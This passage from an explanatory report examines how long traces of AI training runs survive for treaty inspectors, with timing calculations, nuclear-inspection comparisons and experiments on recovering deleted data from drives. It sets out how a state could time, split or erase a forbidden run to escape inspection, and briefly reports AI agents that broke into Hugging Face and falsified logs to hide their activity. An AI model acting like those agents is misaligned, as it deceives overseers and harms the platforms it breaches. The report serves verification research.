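# How long evidence of past AI training survives for later inspection

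## What after-the-fact inspection is and what a training run leaves behind

Training is the computation that turns a large body of data into a working AI model. Governments worried about powerful models could agree to limit the size of that computation, but each would want to check that the others were complying. One low-tech way is to send inspectors into data centers, the buildings that house the computers. Because inspectors visit only at intervals, a training run can begin after one visit and end before the next. They then have to work from what the run left behind, such as files, logs, worn chips, electricity records, and the memories of the staff. This is after-the-fact inspection, and it works only if such evidence lasts until inspectors look for it.

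The Verifier checks compliance and may be another government or an international body. The Prover runs the data center and must show that it complied. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the Prover is a state with ample money and skill, and suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other's compliance.

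Inspection matters when a Prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. A government that has decided to abandon an agreement can refuse to admit inspectors, and the Verifier then needs no forensic evidence to recognize the breach. But if a government wants to keep the benefits of the agreement, or fears the response to a breach, it has to consider what inspectors might find on their next visit. Evidence that may not survive can still restrain such a government, as long as it cannot be confident that the evidence is gone.

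A trace is any record, object or physical change that a run leaves behind. Its survival time (R) is how long after the run ends someone can still find and read it. R has to be longer than the wait between the end of the run and the next visit. The inspection interval (I) is the time between two consecutive visits, and the run length (L) is the time from the start of the run to its end. If a run begins after one visit and ends before the next, the wait is at most I − L.

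The choice of how long that interval should be is partly political. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. The proposed inspections would have followed suspicious tremors, but if inspections were instead scheduled evenly through the year, three would be about 122 days apart and seven about 52.

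Daley also objects to the whole approach because discovering a forbidden run after the Prover has trained and copied the model gives the Verifier no warning, so he wants monitoring during the run. The objection is sound for prevention but has less force against deterrence, since a Prover that expects to be caught and penalized may never start the run.

### The legal and diplomatic position in late 2026

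No treaty with inspections of AI training was in force in October 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a two-day summit in Washington in September without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November ("super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments on the dialogue's purpose, which is to exchange views on risks and benefits, alongside a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither article's passage on the dialogue mentions inspections.

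The United States and China made more announcements about AI in the autumn but appointed no inspectors. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two countries to share practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin approved a declaration in Shenzhen that contained no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent later described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving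 AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In the United States, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of models. None of the milestones the White House announced caps the size of a training run or provides for a foreign inspector.

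Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to win an international AI safety "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what form it would take, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek account of reporting by Politico.

### How a training run works

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Training adjusts the weights until the output is useful.

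The work runs on accelerators, chips specialised for AI computation. A large run uses thousands of them or more, joined by a fast network. An engineer submits the run as a job. A program called the scheduler picks the machines, starts the job on them, and records who requested it, which machines it used and when it began and ended. The machines load the starting weights into memory, and then a loop begins:

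1. The machines read a batch of training data. For a language model this is typically some millions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.
2. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the program measures the error.
3. The accelerators calculate, for every weight, which direction of change would have reduced the error, and combine their results over the network.
4. The program moves every weight slightly in that direction and fetches the next batch.

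Hardware often fails at this scale, so the program saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which is a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. The weights at the end of the loop are the trained model. Developers usually train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, then copy it to the machines that answer users' requests. Running a finished model is called inference, and it can use the same chips as training.

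The usual measure of a run's size is its total of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, regard a FLOP threshold as an imperfect but fairly straightforward way to single out advanced systems, and put the largest runs of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. A hypothetical hidden run ten times that size, which trains a model of one trillion weights, gives a sense of the quantities. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. The run therefore gets through

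10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. (The rule assumes that every weight takes part in every prediction. Many models use only some of their weights at a time, and could process more data for the same total.) With batches of 16 million tokens, the loop repeats about a million times.

The finished model in this example run takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on one ordinary drive. Common training methods store several extra numbers for each weight in a checkpoint, so at 14 bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up 14 terabytes. A thousand checkpoints would take up 14 petabytes. Even operators with nothing to hide have good reason to delete old checkpoints during the run, so an inspector learns very little from finding only a few.

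The product of the run is thus small and easy to copy, while the equipment that produced it is large and fixed in place. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* bases much of its case for checking computing power on this difference, since data and algorithms spread easily, whereas chips are physical and inspectors can count them.

### The traces and who holds them

| Trace | What it consists of | Who holds it |
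|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | Copies of the model on drives or in backup storage | The Prover |
| Logs | The scheduler's job records, messages from the training program, network and storage records | The Prover, or a cloud company that rents it the machines |
| Device counters | Running tallies inside accelerators and drives, such as energy used, memory errors corrected or bytes written | The Prover, in the hardware and often in a monitoring database |
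| Chip wear | Gradual electrical changes in transistors, caused by use and heat | The Prover, in the chips themselves |
| Meter data | The power that the site drew over time | The electricity supplier or grid operator, as well as the Prover |
| Images | Satellite photographs and heat readings of buildings and cooling equipment | Satellite companies and governments |
| Human memory | What engineers, technicians and contractors did and saw | The people themselves |

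Checkpoints are most useful to a Verifier when combined with the run's data and settings. These three make up a training transcript, which someone could use to repeat part of the computation and compare the result.

Most of the detailed evidence about the computation is inside the Prover's own building, and most evidence elsewhere describes the site only from a distance. That outside evidence may not be independent, because a state acting as Prover may also control the grid operator. People are the exception, since they can know the details of a run and the Prover can't delete their memories. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined state might stop employees from contacting the Verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews as one remedy.

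Wasil and colleagues are more doubtful about inspecting data centers. They think inspections will probably reveal unauthorized training only if the chips log their own activity. If they are right, an inspector who relies on ordinary equipment can count the chips but cannot tell what they did in the past. Several proposals would address this by creating traces on purpose. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work published by MIRI, a research institute, includes a rule that data centers log chip activity for later audit. In other designs, the chips save snapshots of the weights.

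### Survival, falsification and other uses of the same chips

A trace that survives may still be useless. A job log can last for years and be false. Wear in a chip might be durable and hard to fake, yet look the same after a year of permitted work as after a year of forbidden training. Whether a trace survives, whether it can be falsified and whether it shows that training took place are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

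Falsification is a concern because the Prover's own machines write most of the records. Actors other than states can attempt it too. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests audit trails that use cryptography to make false entries difficult. Such a trail protects only what was entered truthfully, and it has to be running before the disputed work starts.

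The link to training is the hardest of these to establish from outside. MIRI observes that most chips that can run a model can also train one, so a Prover can always claim that its chips were only doing inference. Daley adds that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, which gives the Prover legitimate reasons to withhold details from inspectors. Training does produce distinctive patterns, especially heavy traffic between chips as they combine their results. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption and similar outside measurements can reliably identify the work when a capable state is trying to disguise it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly notes that tamper-detecting power meters can authenticate an energy measurement but cannot show what the chip was computing.

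Compute accounting compares the computation that a facility could have done with the computation that it declared. A site with 10,000 accelerators has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the Prover declares jobs that used 80 million and the Verifier confirms them, perhaps by re-running a sample, then 7.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, and no forbidden run at the site can have used more than that. The method needs trustworthy traces of every other job, but no trace of the forbidden run. One weakness is that re-running jobs requires a data center that both sides trust. Another is that small remainders at many sites may add up to a violation, because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could carry out a large run together.

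### What different kinds of study can show

No treaty has yet sent inspectors to look for a hidden training run, so the evidence on how long traces survive comes from work on related questions and takes quite different forms. Calculations show exactly what follows from assumed chip speeds, run lengths and inspection schedules, but they are only as reliable as those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can show that a deleted file is recoverable, or that a chip slows with use and how quickly, but only for a few devices under conditions the experimenter chose.

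Studies of working data centers show what operators record and keep. These operators are rarely trying to deceive anyone, so a log they keep for years might last only minutes with a Prover who has something to hide. Reports of past investigations cover people who destroyed or forged evidence, but they are a biased sample because they leave out concealments that fully succeeded.

Proposed designs need the most caution because they describe how a trace would behave if somebody built the system as specified and nobody found a way around it. Experts disagree, for example, about whether hardware that verifies its own use can be built. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

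## Run lengths and inspection intervals compared by calculation

Simple arithmetic relates the length of a run (L), the survival time of its traces (R) and the interval between visits (I), and gives the minimum R for a trace to be of any use to a Verifier.

### The timing condition

A run is open to discovery while it is in progress and for R days afterwards, a window of L + R days.

Suppose that visits come every I days and the Prover knows the dates. Its best plan is to start as soon as one visit ends, and it escapes if the window closes before the next visit, that is, if

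L + R ≤ I.

To catch this Prover, a trace has to last longer than I − L days.

Some Provers can't time a run so neatly, perhaps because the chips or the data arrive late. If the run starts at a random moment between two regular visits, a visit falls inside the window with probability

min(1, (L + R)/I).

The Verifier could also make unannounced visits at random moments, averaging one every I days. The window then contains (L + R)/I visits on average, and the probability that it contains at least one is

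1 − exp(−(L + R)/I).

Random visits are always less likely than regular visits to catch a Prover that starts at random, because they sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. The difference is small when L + R is short compared with I, but it reaches 37 percentage points when the two are equal. But a Prover cannot plan around random visits, so they have some chance of discovering a run even where a known schedule has none.

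These formulas are elementary arithmetic, not findings from a study. They also assume that inspectors recognise every surviving trace, which is generous. If inspectors recognise surviving evidence on only a fraction p of visits, the last formula becomes 1 − exp(−p(L + R)/I), so a team that misses the evidence half the time does no better than a perfect team that visits half as often.

### How long the example run takes

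Take an accelerator with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%, which is the share of the peak that the training program achieves in practice. On 100,000 such chips, the example run takes

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. On a million chips it takes 2.9 days, if engineers can keep that many equally busy.

The first figure can be checked against a real run. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, xAI trained Grok 3 with about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At that pace, 10^26 FLOP takes 26 days. The 40% utilisation may still be too high for many developers. When Epoch AI estimates what developers spend on training, it assumes 15–35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data. At those rates, the run on 100,000 chips would take between 33 and 77 days.

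Newer chips shorten the run further. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's accelerators, which together match two million H100s. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so an average 2026 TPU is equivalent to about 2.5 of the chips in the example. If that ratio holds for training, the run takes 11.6 days on 100,000 TPUs and 28 hours on a million.

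With visits every 90 days, the chance that at least one falls inside the window is:

| Chips | Run length | Regular visits, R = 0 | Regular visits, R = 60 days | Random visits, R = 0 | Random visits, R = 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 10^15 FLOP/s | 28.9 days | 32% | 99% | 27% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 days | 3% | 70% | 3% | 50% |
| 100,000 at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 11.6 days | 13% | 80% | 12% | 55% |
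| 1,000,000 at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.2 days | 1% | 68% | 1% | 49% |

The regular-visit columns apply only to a Prover that starts at a random moment. A Prover that knows the schedule escapes in every row, even when traces last 60 days. In the first row, the run and the 60-day trace together last 88.9 days, about a day less than the 90 days between visits. To catch this Prover, the trace would have to last more than 61 days in the first row and almost 89 in the last.

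On the largest clusters, the run is so short that nearly all the chance of discovery comes from R. To catch the run in progress, inspectors would need to visit almost every day.

### How long real runs take, and how long they could

Epoch AI's table of notable models includes six trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Their runs lasted between 89 days (Meta's Llama 3.1-405B) and 104 days (Mistral Large). OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) took 95 days, and Grok 3 (February 2025) took 90 days with about 17 times as much computation. Some models trained with less computation took longer, such as Falcon-180B at 180 days and LG's EXAONE 4.0 at 133 days. EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, is the newest model in the table, so the table includes no models released in 2026.

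Over longer periods, training runs have grown longer, though the rate depends on the sample. Among notable models, run length has grown 1.2-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI finds growth of 1.4-fold a year since 2020 for large language models that were among the five biggest at release. The six largest runs don't show this growth, so extrapolating from it is risky.

There is also an economic argument for a ceiling. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer that must finish by a fixed deadline T and has to choose a starting date S. Chips improve at a rate g, so the computation that each dollar buys is proportional to

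e^(gS) × (T − S).

A developer that waits to start training gets better chips but has less time to use them. The two effects balance when the run length, T − S, equals 1/g, where g is the yearly rate of improvement. If only hardware improves, at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best run length is about 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms, at a rate of 0.541 a year, shortens it to 1.2 years, and adding budget growth shortens it to 6.5 months. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer buys better chips during the run but keeps its original algorithms, which gives 10.2 months.

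With newer estimates of these rates, Epoch AI puts the limit at 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2) and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a limit of one year and expects frontier runs to reach it in March 2029. One of Epoch's researchers still defended the argument as an upper bound in a reply to *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post that tested the 2022 model.

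A ceiling of this kind gives a Verifier little assurance. It assumes that developers are racing, and a treaty that slowed the race would lower g and make longer runs worthwhile. More importantly, inspections have to catch the shortest run that breaks the limit, and that run is getting shorter. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a leading run has grown 1.69-fold a year and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Together, these shorten a run of fixed size by a factor of about 2.4 every year. At that rate, the 26 days that Grok 3's cluster would have needed for 10^26 FLOP become 11 days a year later and less than five the year after that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is fast enough to support this trend. The forum post had already raised the possibility that periodic in-person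 inspections would miss a sufficiently fast run.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes runs longer. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, and the program adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that succeeded. Chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which uses them less efficiently, and Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of only 5–20%. If the whole example run were reinforcement learning, it would take 58 to 231 days on 100,000 of the older chips.

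But reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already finished pre-training, and the developer can leave a gap between the two stages. An agreement would have to specify whether L covers all the stages together. If L applied to each stage separately, a Prover could keep every stage under the limit. Developers can also split training across sites. Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained across several clusters, so the computation at any one site may be much smaller than the total.

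### How often inspectors could visit

Nuclear inspections give the best guide to what states have accepted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, sets its visits by how quickly a state could misuse the material. An older edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives three goals for timely detection, which apply where the agency has not concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities:

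- one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor
- three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or a reactor before it could serve in a weapon.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the underlying principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state needs to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 glossary estimates conversion time at 7–10 days for plutonium metal and one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, so the one-month goal is already looser than the principle implies. If the same principle governed AI, the inspection interval would roughly match the run length, so inspectors would visit a cluster of 100,000 older chips monthly and a cluster of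 a million new chips daily.

Monthly visits are more useful to nuclear inspectors than to inspectors of AI chips because diverted nuclear material stays missing. If a state removes eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, the material is still gone when the inspectors come, although the state can try to hide the gap, for instance by borrowing material from another facility. More frequent visits mainly lead to earlier discovery. A forbidden training run, by contrast, leaves all the chips in place, and a visit that comes too late may find no evidence of it.

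In practice the average interval is longer than a month. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. That is a little over two per facility, or roughly one every five months, although the agency visits sensitive sites more often.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed still fewer visits to each site. It entered into force in February 2011, was extended in 2021 for five years (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2024), and then lapsed. Each side could make ten inspections a year at the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases, and could visit no more than two facilities twice. That averages one visit about every 36 days across a whole country.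 For a particular base, the average interval could not be shorter than six months, and for most bases it was at least a year. The treaty was unusually intrusive. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements for the intensity of their verification and ranked only New START's predecessor, START I, higher.

Inspectors have an 18% chance of discovering the example run if they visit at random once a year on average, traces last 60 days and the run uses 100,000 chips of the 2026 kind. An interval of 90 days would be demanding but within the range that states have accepted for nuclear material. Cost might not be the obstacle, since Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same as states already pay to check nuclear facilities, or less. However,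 he assumes that the chips have built-in verification mechanisms, which makes inspecting them easier than searching ordinary machines for evidence.

Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, while an earlier IAEA system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones. The intervals above apply only to sites the Verifier knows about. Until someone finds a secret data center, its inspection interval is infinite, so no finite survival time is long enough.

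At the other extreme, inspectors could stay permanently. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on this and other cases to recommend continuous monitoring of computing facilities, backed up by inspections. If that monitoring works, how long evidence survives matters much less at the sites it covers.

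### Notice periods and the time needed to erase files

Random inspections depend on surprise, which treaties limit. Under New START, inspectors had four hours after arriving in the country to name the site they wanted to see. The host then had one hour to stop relevant objects from leaving the site and 24 hours to bring the inspectors there. The Chemical Weapons Convention is slower when one state demands a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another. The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' warning before the team lands and may take up to 108 hours after the landing to let it into the site, so the total can reach five days.

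Files can be erased in less time than that. At an assumed writing speed of one gigabyte per second, a drive can overwrite the example run's two terabytes of weights in 33 minutes. Overwriting a thousand full checkpoints, 14 petabytes spread over a thousand drives working in parallel, would take about four hours. New START's one-hour freeze was effective because missiles are big and the rule covered only objects large enough to be or contain one, but a drive that holds a trained model fits in a pocket.

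Advance notice also weakens detection during the run itself, which had seemed the easiest time to catch it. A Prover that learns of a visit a day ahead could halt an unfinished run and delete its files, so inspectors would find the chips idle or doing permitted work. If the Prover can remove a trace within the notice period, the chance of discovery is close to zero, even if the formulas give a higher one. The formulas hold only for traces that outlast the notice period, either because they take longer to erase or because somebody else holds them.

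Some of the delay before an inspection is political. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual patterns in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. This would remove the wait for an accusation, but the inspected state would still get whatever notice the treaty allowed.

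### Slower runs and split runs

So far the Prover has used a large cluster and finished quickly. It might prefer to use fewer chips, which are easier to hire, power and hide among other work. The example run needs about 2.9 million chip-days on the older hardware, so a Prover that knows the schedule and wants to finish between two visits needs at least

2.9 million ÷ (I − R)

chips. With visits every 90 days and no surviving traces, that is about 32,000. Traces that last 60 days raise it to 96,000, and traces that last 80 days to 290,000. If they last 90 days or more, no number of chips is enough. So even a trace that falls short of the full interval has some value, because it forces the violator to assemble a bigger and more conspicuous cluster.

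A Prover with fewer chips can split the run instead. It trains for a while after each visit, saves a checkpoint, stops early enough for the traces to fade before the next visit, and resumes when the inspectors have left. With I = 90 and R = 60, it has 30 days to train in each interval. A site with 10,000 of the older chips needs 289 days of training, so it would finish after about 2.3 years. Without surviving traces, the same site could train almost until each visit and finish in under ten months. Splitting therefore avoids the timing condition whenever R is shorter than I, but in this example the run takes roughly three times as long. How much the delay matters depends on how fast others are moving. In a race, 2.3 years is far beyond Epoch's estimate of the longest worthwhile run, but a government that expects its rivals to comply may be willing to wait.

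If inspectors visit at random times, splitting a run increases the Prover's risk of discovery, because each piece leaves its own traces. Suppose the Prover divides the run on 100,000 older chips into three pieces, at least 60 days apart. The total time in which a visit could discover the run rises from 89 days to 209, and the chance of a visit in that time rises from 63% to 90%. The Prover must also keep a checkpoint during the pauses, though it could store it away from the site.

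Dividing the work among several declared sites also makes a visit during the run more likely. If inspectors visit each of four sites independently and at random, once every 90 days on average, the chance that at least one visit coincides with a 29-day run is 72%, compared with 27% for a single site. The extra visits raise the risk of detection only if inspectors can recognise a quarter of a run as part of something forbidden.

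That condition is the weak point in all of these calculations. A run on 10,000 chips lasts longer than three inspection intervals, so unless the Prover pauses it, inspectors who come at regular intervals are certain to visit during the run. But in a data center with 100,000 chips, the run uses only a tenth of them, and whether the inspectors notice it depends on how many chips they sample and what they can learn from each.

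The IAEA faces the same problem with nuclear material. Its glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes enough material for a bomb at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to that quantity. Inspectors look for the first with interim inventory checks and for the second by balancing the material accounts over a longer period. The counterpart for data centers is to carry compute accounts over from one interval to the next, so that a few unexplained chip-hours at each visit add up to a total large enough to investigate.

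## Experiments on recovering deleted weights and checkpoints

Overwriting the example run's weights takes about half an hour, but it erases them only if the new data replaces the old, as it normally does on a magnetic disk. A flash drive, which stores data in chips, writes new data elsewhere and can leave the old data in place. Experiments have measured how much remains, though their results may be irrelevant for encrypted drives, which can make the data unreadable by destroying the key in under a second.

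### How drives delete files

A file system keeps an index of where the pieces of each file are. Deleting a file removes its entry from the index and marks the space as free, but leaves the contents in place. On a magnetic disk, the contents remain until the system reuses the space, which may take years on an idle disk, and ordinary recovery software can often find them. Overwriting normally prevents recovery. In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* that they knew of no public demonstration of bulk recovery from a magnetic disk after standard overwriting.

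Flash memory can't overwrite data in place. It writes in small units called pages but erases only in blocks, typically of 64 to 256 pages in the chips of that time. When a program changes a file, a controller inside the drive writes the new version to an empty page and updates an internal map so that the old address leads to the new page. The computer can no longer read the old version, but it remains on the chips. Later, a background process called garbage collection copies the pages still in use out of the block and erases the rest along with it. The controller also moves data to spread writes evenly across the chips, so that none wears out early.

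Flash drives also have more capacity than advertised, between 6% and 25% more in the drives that Wei and colleagues examined. The controller uses this spare area for internal maintenance. Users can't address it directly, so they can't be sure of overwriting the data in it.

### Experiments on flash drives

Wei and colleagues filled drives with a recognisable 88-byte pattern, repeated five times in every 512-byte sector, and then tried to erase it. They took the drives apart, read the chips directly and counted the copies that remained. The reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated a simpler version would cost $200. In a separate test, they wrote 1,000 small files to a drive and found up to 16 old copies of some files.

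| Method of erasure | What remained on the flash drives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 4–91% of the file |
| Overwriting a single file, 14 methods | 4–76% of the file in each method's worst run |
| Overwriting all free space 100 times | 79–87% of the deleted data |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Usually nothing after two passes, but about 1% on one drive after 20 |
| The drive's built-in erase command, on seven drives whose contents the researchers could check | Nothing on four drives; everything on one that reported success; two more failed under some conditions and reported the failure |
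| Strong magnetic fields, on seven separate chips | Everything |

These results suggest that if a Prover deletes or overwrites a few incriminating files on a working flash drive, pieces of those files will often remain. Erasing the whole drive is more reliable, but it also removes permitted files, and an inspector may notice that they are missing.

However, the drives were early models, and the researchers searched for remains on drives that had not returned to ordinary use. With the newer TRIM command, the operating system marks addresses that no longer hold useful data, so the drive's garbage collection can clear them without waiting for new data. King (2011) tested 15 flash drives and one magnetic disk in *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention*. When both the drive and the operating system supported TRIM, he could recover nothing in most cases. King warns that the command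 can clear a disk in seconds, and that the amount of data a drive retains depends partly on its manufacturer's version of garbage collection.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that TRIM had no reliable effect on data security. Both findings can be true if a drive stops returning deleted data to the computer before it has erased the chips. A laboratory that opens the drive might then find data that an inspector using ordinary software would miss. But a drive can keep erasing deleted data whenever it has power, so even a seized drive can lose evidence if someone leaves it running.

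Inspectors could find out in advance which drives are worth opening. *Black box forensic and antiforensic characteristics of solid state drives* describes tests that show, without opening a drive, whether it uses TRIM, garbage collection or compression, and reports results for three drives from different manufacturers. A Verifier that knew which drive models a data center used could test identical drives beforehand, although the Prover could run the same tests and choose the models that retain the least deleted data.

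### Encrypted drives and the current standard

Many drives encrypt everything they store with an internal key. Destroying the key leaves the encrypted data in place but makes it unreadable. One drive that Wei and colleagues tested took less than a second to do this. They could not confirm that the key was gone, because taking the drive apart reveals only encrypted data whether or not the key survives. Given the bugs they found in other erase commands, they thought it too optimistic to trust manufacturers to destroy keys properly.

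The main US reference on erasing drives is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, also known as SP 800-88. NIST, the US standards institute, published the second revision in September 2025. In the July draft of that revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) define sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and distinguish three methods:

- *Clear* protects against simple recovery through the drive's ordinary interface.
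- *Purge* defeats the best laboratory techniques but may leave the drive usable.
- *Destroy* defeats the same techniques and leaves the drive unusable.

Under these definitions, a Verifier who takes a drive apart may still recover data if the Prover has only cleared it, but not if the Prover has properly purged it. The draft warns that overwriting may miss the spare area of a flash drive, and it advises against the old practice of overwriting magnetic disks many times, because the extra passes add very little protection. Hasty physical destruction may also fail, because bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it can leave parts that a laboratory can still read, so damaged drives are worth collecting.

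In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard count destroying an encryption key as a form of purging and say it takes a fraction of a second. The drive must have encrypted the data from the start, and every copy of the key must be destroyed, including any in a backup or with a third party. According to NIST, the final revision refers readers to other standards for most techniques but keeps detailed advice on key destruction, including when keys managed outside the drive are acceptable.

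Given the condition about copies, an agreement could require the Prover to deposit its drive keys in a place that neither side could open alone. Destroying the drive's own copy would then no longer make the data unreadable. However, misuse of the deposited keys would expose a great deal of unrelated material. The Prover could also still encrypt checkpoints in software, with a different key, before they reached the drive. An inspector with the deposited key would then find only random-looking data. That might justify questions, although honest operators also encrypt their files.

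### How much data the example run stores, and where

The 14 bytes per weight in a full checkpoint come from four numbers that training programs commonly keep. Two are copies of the weight, a two-byte version used for most calculations and a more precise four-byte version. The other two are four-byte running averages, one of recent corrections to the weight and one of the squares of those corrections.

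Most storage systems keep more than one copy in case a drive fails. With three copies and drives of 30 terabytes, the totals are:

| What the Prover keeps | One copy | Three copies | Drives filled by three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 TB | 6 TB | Less than 1 |
| 1 full checkpoint | 14 TB | 42 TB | 2 |
| 10 full checkpoints | 140 TB | 420 TB | 14 |
| 100 full checkpoints | 1.4 PB | 4.2 PB | 140 |
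| 1,000 full checkpoints | 14 PB | 42 PB | 1,400 |

If the run lasts 29 days and saves a checkpoint every hour, it writes about 9.7 petabytes, counting one copy of each checkpoint, even if the Prover only ever keeps the latest three. Each save also raises the drives' own counters of bytes written.

Each accelerator holds only part of the model, so the training program usually divides a checkpoint into many files, called shards. The storage system then cuts each file into pieces and spreads them over many drives to save time. Backup software may copy some of the files, and engineers make further copies to test or deploy the model. The Prover has to find every copy, and one that an engineer forgot in a backup can outlast everything on the main system.

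Scattering also makes it easier for inspectors to find evidence by sampling. Suppose a site has 1,000 drives and 20 of them still hold readable fragments. If inspectors examine 100 drives chosen at random, they have about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20. But reading chips directly, as Wei and colleagues did, destroys the drive, so the Verifier would need the right to take 100 drives away and would have to pay for them.

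Each drive would also hold little of the checkpoint. If a 14-terabyte checkpoint is spread evenly over 1,000 drives, each holds 14 gigabytes. If 1% of that survives deletion, each drive still has 140 megabytes, enough for the complete records of only 10 million of the model's trillion weights.

Ordinary use of the cluster gradually overwrites even these fragments. A cluster that saves a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour writes 336 terabytes a day, which fills 10 petabytes of storage in about 30 days. If a permitted run of the same size follows the forbidden one, most of the deleted data could be gone within a month without anyone trying to hide it, and sooner if the drives use TRIM. This estimate is rough because some storage may sit idle while the rest is busy, but an inspector who comes every 90 days can't rely on recovering deleted checkpoints.

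### Recognising a fragment of a model

Recognizing fragments of a hidden checkpoint is one of an inspector's main problems, and the flash experiments avoided it because the researchers knew the pattern they were looking for. Weight files often start with a list of the arrays they contain and their sizes, which would help identify a fragment, but most fragments come from later in the file, which contains only numbers.

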